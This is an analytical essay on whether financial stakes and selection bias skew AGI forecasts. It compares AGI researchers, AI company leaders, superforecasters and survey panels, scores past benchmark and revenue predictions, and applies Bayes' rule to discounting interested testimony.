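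In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed published predictions of human-level AI that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, later corrected the collection and sorted it by the forecaster's field. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median date from people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also polled four groups of experts in 2012, and the AGI researchers gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

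AI Impacts thinks selection explains much of the gap. People who believe that human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers would give earlier dates even if the work itself didn't change their views. Their dates would then be further off than other AI researchers' dates. For example, suppose one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, the two groups' dates are twenty years apart, and the whole field is right on average. The AGI researchers' dates would be eighteen years too early, and the other researchers' dates would be two years too late.

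AGI researchers may forecast earlier dates than their colleagues because they know more about the problem, in which case their dates would be the better ones. AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to exclude and treats twenty years as the most that selection could account for. Futurists' forecasts are slight evidence against the expertise explanation, since futurists named even earlier dates than AGI researchers and presumably knew less about the technical work, but the collection held only six statements by futurists from after 2000 and 13 by AGI researchers. Wishful thinking or self-interest could also have produced the gap. Somebody who joined the field because she expected AGI soon will also need funders to expect it soon, so selection and self-interest would look the same in this collection.

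### Which dates get into print

Selection among forecasters misleads the public only if some groups speak more often than others. AGI researchers were a small part of the field, but they made nearly a third of the post-2000 statements in the collection.

Unusual opinions are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts (2015) points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", probably because people seldom bother to state what they think everybody believes. Writers want to surprise their readers, so someone who expects human-level AI in five years or in three hundred has more reason to write than someone who expects it in fifty.

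Other habits favour only early dates. People who expect AI within ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they write about it more. Those who collect predictions can also overlook a denial. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a person in conversation. The collection included Kurzweil's yes as a prediction of 2029 but left out Kapor's no. If ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who notes down their dates will find no late ones.

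AI Impacts estimated the total effect by comparing public statements with surveys, in which researchers ask everyone the same question. The dates in the public statements were earlier, but by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. Surveys are therefore a fairer way to compare groups, provided that people from each group answer them.

### What LEAP found about company staff

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people's forecasts over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. They answered five or six questions a month, such as what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI in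 2030. The institute pays experts about $2,000 a year and gives prizes for accuracy, so a panellist who exaggerates to please someone may lose money.

Murphy and colleagues compared four groups, two at a time, on the 68 forecasts that had a clear direction, towards more AI progress or less. The groups differed at the 5 per cent level in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8 per cent. If the groups held the same views, chance would produce about 20 such differences. Thirty-two is somewhat more, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered many of the questions and a panellist who expects rapid progress will show it in several answers. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups largely predict similar futures, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress than others.

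The result is weak evidence about the staff of the leading companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at the five that Murphy and colleagues name, which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other leading developers or well-funded AI firms, or had helped to build large models. If the 20 expected a milestone ten years earlier than the economists did, and the other 56 agreed with the economists, the industry average would be only 2.6 years earlier than the economists'. If individual dates have a standard deviation of 15 years, a comparison of the two groups would detect that gap less than one time in five. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between groups have less statistical power than those using the whole panel.

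The laboratory staff who answered may also differ from those who didn't. People at leading AI laboratories were 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of those who took part. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers extra weight in the panel's averages but not in the tests that compared groups, and weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who never replied.

The other groups have stakes too. Some of the policy specialists work for organisations that warn about AI, and 28 per cent of all the experts had ties to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety work, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Reducing these members' weight to 14 per cent made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall results. But that test is weak as well, because even if they expected AGI ten years earlier than the rest, cutting their share by 14 percentage points would move the average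 by only 1.4 years.

The panel also includes superforecasters, who probably have the least stake in AI of anyone on it. In the first three rounds, they expected less AI progress than the experts in 26 per cent of forecasts and more in 4 per cent, with no clear difference in the rest. That would fit a slight bias towards early dates among the experts. But by spring 2026, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

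### The leaders and the panel

The panel's latest dates for AGI come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a round held in April and May. The round defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

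The date of 2050 doesn't account for the 20 per cent chance that the panel won't agree this century. Someone who held all the median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would not put it at 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

The Forecasting Research Institute contrasted the panel's early results with what company leaders said in 2024 and 2025. The table adds the newer AGI dates.

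| Forecaster | What they expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (December 2024) | AI more intelligent than any single person | by the end of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (January 2025) | AI broadly better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (January 2025) | AGI | before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (August 2025) | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early part |
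| LEAP experts (spring 2026) | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | 2047 |

Self-interest is one possible reason for a gap of fifteen to twenty-five years. Altman, Amodei and Musk all needed large sums from outside investors. Hassabis, whose laboratory Google funds from its other businesses, named the latest date of the four. But four people are a small sample, and they differed in other ways.

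The gap could also come from selection, since a person who thinks AGI is fifty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it. Altman was writing about superhuman machines before OpenAI existed. Selection also affects which leaders and remarks people quote. The institute chose predictions it called aggressive, and Hassabis's range doesn't fit its summary that laboratory leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

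Leaders, as insiders, may also know more. Seeing models a few months early wouldn't by itself justify moving a date by twenty years, but an unpublished result could convince someone that the remaining problems are much easier than outsiders think. Company staff would know some of the same things, so a large sample of them would help test this explanation, but the 20 in LEAP are too few.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most economically valuable work, while LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation. LEAP also asks when a majority of its members will agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years if many of them are skeptical. Its date could therefore be later than the one its members would give for AGI itself.

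The institute at first misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. It said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23. So would an expert who sees a 23 per cent chance that everybody will call it rapid. The figure is the share of votes the average expert predicted, so it can't show how likely the panel thought the leaders' forecasts were.

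### Industry and academia in the large surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers since 2016. It held its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that 1,580 researchers gave usable answers. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people before 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date therefore moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, about as much as the old gap between AGI researchers and their colleagues.

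Portfolio doesn't give separate dates for company and university researchers. AI Impacts invited people who published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less there than they used to. If those researchers expect AGI sooner, including more of them would have produced a date earlier than 2042. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied. Murphy and colleagues note that in the first survey of the series, the people who replied had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and that both traits were associated with earlier dates.

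Question wording affected the forecasts more than any group difference described so far. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to automate every occupation, their date was 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task. A company leader and an academic who seem to disagree by twenty years may therefore have been answering different questions.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. For example, the middle half of the economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a chance of between about 7 and 20 per cent, and the middle half of the industry and policy specialists gave it between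 5 and 20 per cent.

In most of their results, though, Karger and colleagues group industry and policy specialists together as "AI experts". Company employees might gain from early dates, and policy researchers from early or late ones, so the combined figures can't isolate the effect of a company stake. Even separate figures would describe only 27 people, and about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey.

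The AI experts did stand out when they predicted what rapid progress would do to the economy. Their median forecast was that it would raise annual growth to 5.3 per cent by 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5 per cent. Higher growth would suit a company selling AI, but the same experts also expected more unemployment than the economists did (8 per cent against 6) and a lower income for the typical household. People shaping their answers to promote AI would probably have left out the last two predictions.

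People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different timelines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models. This variation makes the effect of a stake harder to detect, because researchers need many people per group to find a modest gap between those with a stake and those without.

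### Following people into and out of the companies

A better design would follow the same people as their stakes change. Suppose researchers ask 200 academics in 2026 when they expect AGI, and ask them again in 2028, by which time 40 have joined AI companies. The average forecast has moved from 2045 to 2035 among those who joined, and from 2046 to 2041 among the others. Both groups' forecasts moved earlier, perhaps because AI improved, but the forecasts of those who joined moved five years further. The kind of selection that AI Impacts described can't explain the extra five years, since the two groups had almost the same average forecast in 2026.

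Joining a company also gives people inside information, which could explain those five years just as well as their shares could. People who leave could help separate the two explanations, because they keep much of that knowledge but may sell their shares. If those who sell then push their forecasts back more than those who don't, the shares may have been affecting their forecasts. But someone who expects AGI soon has a good reason not to sell, so the forecast could be why they kept the shares.

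Comparing staff with and without shares in the same company has a similar problem if staff can choose how they are paid. The comparison would work better if the company decided. For example, if it halved the shares it gives to new staff from 1 July, people hired in June and July would know about the same amount and have similar reasons for joining, but the June group would get twice as many shares. If the June group then forecast earlier dates, the shares would be the most likely reason.

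None of the comparisons above uses either design. The closest is in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 follow-up with some of the researchers who had answered the first AI Impacts survey. Their forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence had not changed significantly, but only 49 people answered that question both times. If five of them had joined companies in between, only a very large shift in those five people's forecasts would have been detectable.

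LEAP could do better, because it records where its members work when they enrol and will run for at least three years. In the spring of 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered a question they had answered the previous summer. But only 20 members work at the five named companies, so few are likely to join or leave one in that time. The institute would probably have to recruit many more company staff and ask them what shares they hold.

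## Whose AI forecasts have turned out too early, and whose too late?

Comparing groups' forecasts shows who expects AGI sooner, but not who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date of 2050 for AGI, which can't be scored for decades. Shorter-term forecasts about test scores, computer code and company revenue have come due, and the errors depend on the subject. People with little to gain mostly predicted progress on test scores too late. Company leaders often predicted AI's effects at work too early, and nearly everybody predicted its revenue growth too late.

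A forecast score that is too low also means the forecast was too late. If a forecaster expects a model to score 40 per cent by December and it scores 60, it passed 40 sooner than she expected.

### Test scores rose faster than most people expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

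| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, but both groups thought all of them unlikely. The results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones, because the same improvement in language models produced them all.

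The superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 32 times the actual amount. The experts were further off on both, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The experts also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate there.

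Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. A question that resolves in 2030 may provide better evidence about AGI. The experts gave a 9 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 1 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view, but if he doesn't, the result will hardly separate the groups, since the experts gave that outcome 91 per cent and the superforecasters 99.

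Earlier contests also produced forecasts that were too late. From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, collected forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other tests. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports instead that experts did worse than the forecasters. In both accounts, scores rose faster than either group expected.

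The panel of experts that the institute has followed since 2025 made a similar error. At the end of that year, its median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Luck may have helped GPT-5.2, because a model that can solve one in five such problems will solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. But a success rate of one in five would still have beaten the 14 per cent forecast for 2026.

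People who believed in rapid progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its monthly newsletter, to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
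|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too early |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | too late |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too late |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
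| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too late |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | too early |

Two-thirds of these people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent, which helped them. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may also have been better than it looks. Epoch AI's reviewer doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because estimates put the error rate at only 5 to 10 per cent. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A program that fixed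 every fault properly might therefore have scored only 84 per cent.

Forecasters' largest error on a test was for Cybench, partly because many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might bring scrutiny. The companies reported them anyway. Some respondents reasoned the same way about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent saw a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers from medium to high in 2025, and it did. In both cases, adjusting for the companies' incentives made the forecasts worse, because those incentives mattered less than forecasters thought.

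### What leaders and enthusiasts said AI would do

Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2019 essay on the "AI timelines scam", graded twelve predictions about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*. Nine predicted more than happened. One was partly right, and the sceptic Gary Marcus was right that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list. The only prediction that proved too late was her own, that models would keep failing a word puzzle.

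Taylor acknowledges that her collection is a convenience sample, and that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect a lot from AI. The collection includes an anonymous account that predicted a score of 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result was about 37 per cent. Individual enthusiasts could therefore be much too early about test scores, even though the median forecaster was too late about them.

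In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months. Taylor marked this "False in the relevant sense" and added that counting lines was not a relevant measure. Amodei was plainly too early if he meant all the code in the world, but closer if he meant his own company's. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that AI was writing over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Even by this measure he seems to have been some months too early.

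A third measure is how much faster programmers work, which can change very little even when AI writes most of the lines of code. Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of her week typing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and talking to colleagues. If AI writes 90 per cent of the lines, it saves her at most 18 per cent of her time, and she has to spend some of that checking what it wrote. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

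Elon Musk's claims are easier to grade. In 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025, which Taylor called mostly false because AI's abilities are uneven. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He had moved the deadline back a year while making a bolder claim with more certainty. On 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the new deadline, some of the forecasters who expect AI to advance fastest still predicted that an AI better than all human researchers would arrive in 2027.

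Anthropic's boldest forecast is nearly due. In 2025 it told the American government to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6 per cent. Redwood works on AI safety, so the author had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

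A forecast can also miss by getting the event right and the year wrong. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, and finds that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this prediction a miss a year later, shortly before it came true. An OpenAI employee gave a 60 per cent chance that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025, and Taylor marked this prediction false. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, the employee's prediction was less than a year too early.

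### Two scenarios

Most AI forecasts give little detail about the years before their endpoint, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included numbers throughout *AI 2027* so that readers could check the scenario as time passed. They checked it themselves in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which Eli Lifland helped to write, compares each quantity's actual change with the predicted change. For example, a score that was predicted to rise by 20 points in 2025 but rose by 13 would have moved at 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

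The group put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace overall. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75 per cent. But seven of them concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative than what models could do, so it averaged by subject instead. This lowered its own scenario's score, which is some evidence of honest grading. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 51 months, until mid-2029. The group then added about a year because it expected computing power to grow more slowly.

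Some of the shortfall came from a wrong starting point. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, admits that before METR's trial appeared, it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. A member of the team argued on the blog Second Thoughts that the very low grade for this item mostly reflected that correction, and that revenue was by then ahead of the scenario.

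Nine months later, the same group thought reality was ahead of the scenario on the quantity it cared about most, how much AI was speeding up AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's dates had moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier by August 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. All of them now expected AI better than a company's entire human research staff in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such AI only an even chance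 of arriving before 2029.

The February and November results can both be right, because one covers many quantities in 2025 and the other covers the speed of research at one company in late 2026. The five-month lead is uncertain because METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the low end could eliminate the lead. Lifland and colleagues also said they had published quickly and might have made errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

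*Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, published in June 2024, has a mixed record so far. He called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, and that date hasn't passed. He expected spending on AI to climb towards a trillion dollars a year, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year, mostly on data centres. He was wrong that openly published models would fade while American companies kept the best methods secret. Chinese companies publish models that trail the American leaders by months. He may have meant only the very best models, which are still private, but that would weaken his case for guarding them like state secrets, since locking up a model achieves little if anybody can download a similar one half a year later. Aschenbrenner also started an AI investment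 fund, so he has a stake in other people believing his essay.

### Revenue

AI developers' revenue has exceeded expectations, when it should have fallen short if their forecasts were mainly sales talk. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected faster progress than almost anybody, but they still guessed only about half of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning by the end of 2025. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

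Anthropic underestimated its own growth as well. According to Clubic's *It surprised us* (May 2026), Amodei said that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate they roughly tripled in three months, while the plan allowed for a rise of about 80 per cent. Some companies set their plans low so that they can beat them, but this is a bad idea for computing capacity, because a company that buys too little has to turn customers away.

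Aschenbrenner was too early about revenue, though not by much. He expected a single company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Their combined rate was above his figure, but neither company had reached it alone.

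### Does the error follow the interest?

Forecasts by superforecasters, who had little to gain from AI, were too late, while those by Musk and Amodei, who were raising billions of dollars for it, were too early. Incentive bias would produce this pattern, but the two groups were forecasting different things. Nobody has scored the 2022 superforecasters on how much code AI would write in 2025, or Amodei on the MATH benchmark.

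An honest forecaster could be too early about some AI achievements and too late about others, because passing a test is easier than doing a job. If organising a wedding takes 30 steps and an AI system gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, it will score 97 per cent on a test that marks the steps separately, but it will complete all 30 without a mistake only 40 per cent of the time. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored predictions made that January and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, with several systems achieving perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, while logistics was only on track. The author had found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party on its own, and thought a wedding was still far off.

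Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that when a computer can easily check the result, AI can complete programming tasks about 20 times as long as those it can complete in METR's tests. The author had expected only about four times. On typical tasks inside AI companies, AI can handle tasks only a half to a third as long as in METR's tests. The length of the programming tasks AI can do therefore varies 40- to 60-fold with how easily somebody can check the work. A leader who expects ordinary work to improve as fast as test scores will make forecasts that are too early, even with no financial stake.

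The 2022 forecasting tournament gives this explanation some support. Superforecasters expected AI test scores to rise later than they did, but expected hydrogen prices to fall and carbon capture to grow sooner than they did. The last two depend on factories, customers and permits. The superforecasters had no obvious reason to favor either answer. Two climate questions are a small sample, and energy prices may have skewed both results.

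Beliefs that often go with a stake didn't predict the errors either among people who answered the same questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. According to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, staff of the AI Futures Project, whose influence depends partly on early dates, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did worst on questions where they had expected too much. Only staff who agreed to share their names were included, so colleagues with poor scores may be missing, but the results are hard to reconcile with a strong bias in the forecasts these staff submitted.

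The lag between tests and work doesn't explain why Musk grew more certain as his first deadline approached. Salesmanship or ordinary overconfidence could. Amodei's errors are harder to explain by salesmanship alone, since he expected AI to write the world's code sooner than it did, while his company expected customers to pay for AI later than they did.

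## How far should a forecast be discounted for its maker's interests?

A track record helps listeners only after some of the predicted dates have passed. When Musk or Amodei names a new date, listeners have to decide now how much to believe him, knowing that he may gain from the forecast.

The fact that a forecaster profits from a claim doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Judging whether a claim is true solely by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, accepts that a claim's history can be informative but says that it need not settle whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, in which someone rejects a view because it suits the person who holds it. Its example is a study in which industrialists find that pollution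 from their own factories is within the law. They wanted that result, but the measurements may still be sound.

Ignoring the industrialists' interest would also be a mistake. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out that people reasonably treat medical advice from a doctor differently from the same advice on an anonymous blog. They work out how much the source should matter using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a belief.

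### What he would have said anyway

Under Bayes' rule, how far a forecast should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were true, compared with if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2032, and an executive whose company gains from early dates tells her that it will. She thinks he would say this 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, because he needs investors either way. His forecast should then raise her estimate only to about 34 per cent.

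In 1,000 such conversations, AGI would be coming soon in 300, and he would say so in 285 of them. In the other 700 it would not be, but he would still say "soon" in 560. She would therefore hear "soon" 845 times, and it would be true in 285 of those, or about 34 per cent. His forecast should raise her estimate by only about four points, from 30 per cent to 34.

The table repeats the calculation for other speakers. The percentages they start from are invented.

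| Speaker | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Her estimate after "soon" | Her estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from an early date | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Gains even more from an early date | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% |
| No stake, well informed | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| No stake, poorly informed | 55% | 45% | 34% | 26% |

The weight a statement deserves depends on the ratio between the chance of hearing it if it is true and the chance of hearing it if it is false. For "soon", the ratio is about 1.2 for the first executive and 4 for the well-informed speaker with no stake. If the ratio is one, the statement should not change the listener's estimate, as Hahn and colleagues explain.

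If the first executive says "not soon", though, her estimate should fall to about 10 per cent, just as it would if the neutral expert said so. An executive's "not soon" means more the keener he is to say "soon". Myers (1998) applies this idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't. But such surprises are rare. The first executive says "not soon" in 155 conversations out of 1,000, and the more biased one in 73.

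A forecast of "soon" from an outsider with no stake and little knowledge is no more informative than the same forecast from an executive with a stake. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult a better-informed but more biased adviser, an aligned but less informed one, or both. As the bias grows, the leader may do best to drop the aligned adviser at first, to keep the informed one truthful, but to drop the informed one instead once the bias is larger.

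The weak point is the 80 per cent, which is a guess. If the executive would say "soon" only 40 per cent of the time when that was false, his forecast should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. Anyone who wants to dismiss his forecast can always choose a higher figure.

She also has to be careful when combining forecasts from several executives. If ten of them reached their views independently and all said "soon", the small effects of their forecasts would together raise a probability of 30 per cent to about 70. But they read the same research and see many of the same test scores, so ten forecasts may be little stronger as evidence than one.

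### Checking what he cites

The discount applies to an executive's word. If he also cites a test score, a reader can look it up, and his motive then matters much less. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, from Read the Sequences, explains why with the example of a garden sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. Knowing that it is night makes the path more likely to be slippery, but once we know that the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night adds nothing. Similarly, an expert's opinion suggests that good arguments exist, but someone who has checked the arguments has little more to learn from who made them.

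In May 2026 Anthropic said that its sales were running at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). An investor could have suspected the company of choosing a flattering month. Its October prospectus gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, the Los Angeles Times reported. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which thezvi puts at 45 per cent more than the quarter before. That implies about $11.6 billion for April to June, or $46 billion a year, so the May claim was accurate. This revenue is good evidence that customers want the product, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will come.

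The essay acknowledges that the sprinkler argument has limits. The listener has to be able to follow the technical case, and an expert is more likely than the listener to know of evidence against it. A speaker with a stake may know of such evidence and leave it out. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the best five, each published score will hold up when checked, but the selection will still mislead readers.

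Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision-maker can rely on people who choose which checkable facts to reveal. A shrewd, well-informed decision-maker may need to hear from only one such person. If she knows that a developer ran twenty tests, she can assume that any missing scores are bad, so the developer does better to publish every score that isn't terrible. If she doesn't know which tests exist, she can't make that inference, and hearing from competing parties isn't generally enough. It can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed, as when a sceptic looks for the scores a developer left out. An outside evaluator that picks its own tests also avoids most of the problem.

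People may struggle to separate testimony from evidence. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, start from the intuition that jurors who hear about a witness's bad character will be affected by it even if the judge tells them to ignore it. A reader who has just learned that a company paid for a study might likewise distrust its measurements even after someone else has repeated them.

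### When an interested forecast deserves more weight

A forecast from someone with a stake in it is more informative if something makes him less likely to give it when it is false. American courts apply similar reasoning to hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. They usually exclude hearsay, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804 makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to his own money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true". In *Williamson v. United States*, the Supreme Court reasoned that even people "who are not especially honest" seldom incriminate themselves falsely.

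The Court also read the exception narrowly, to cover only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. By the same logic, an executive who admits that his models are dangerous doesn't become more credible about when they will cure cancer.

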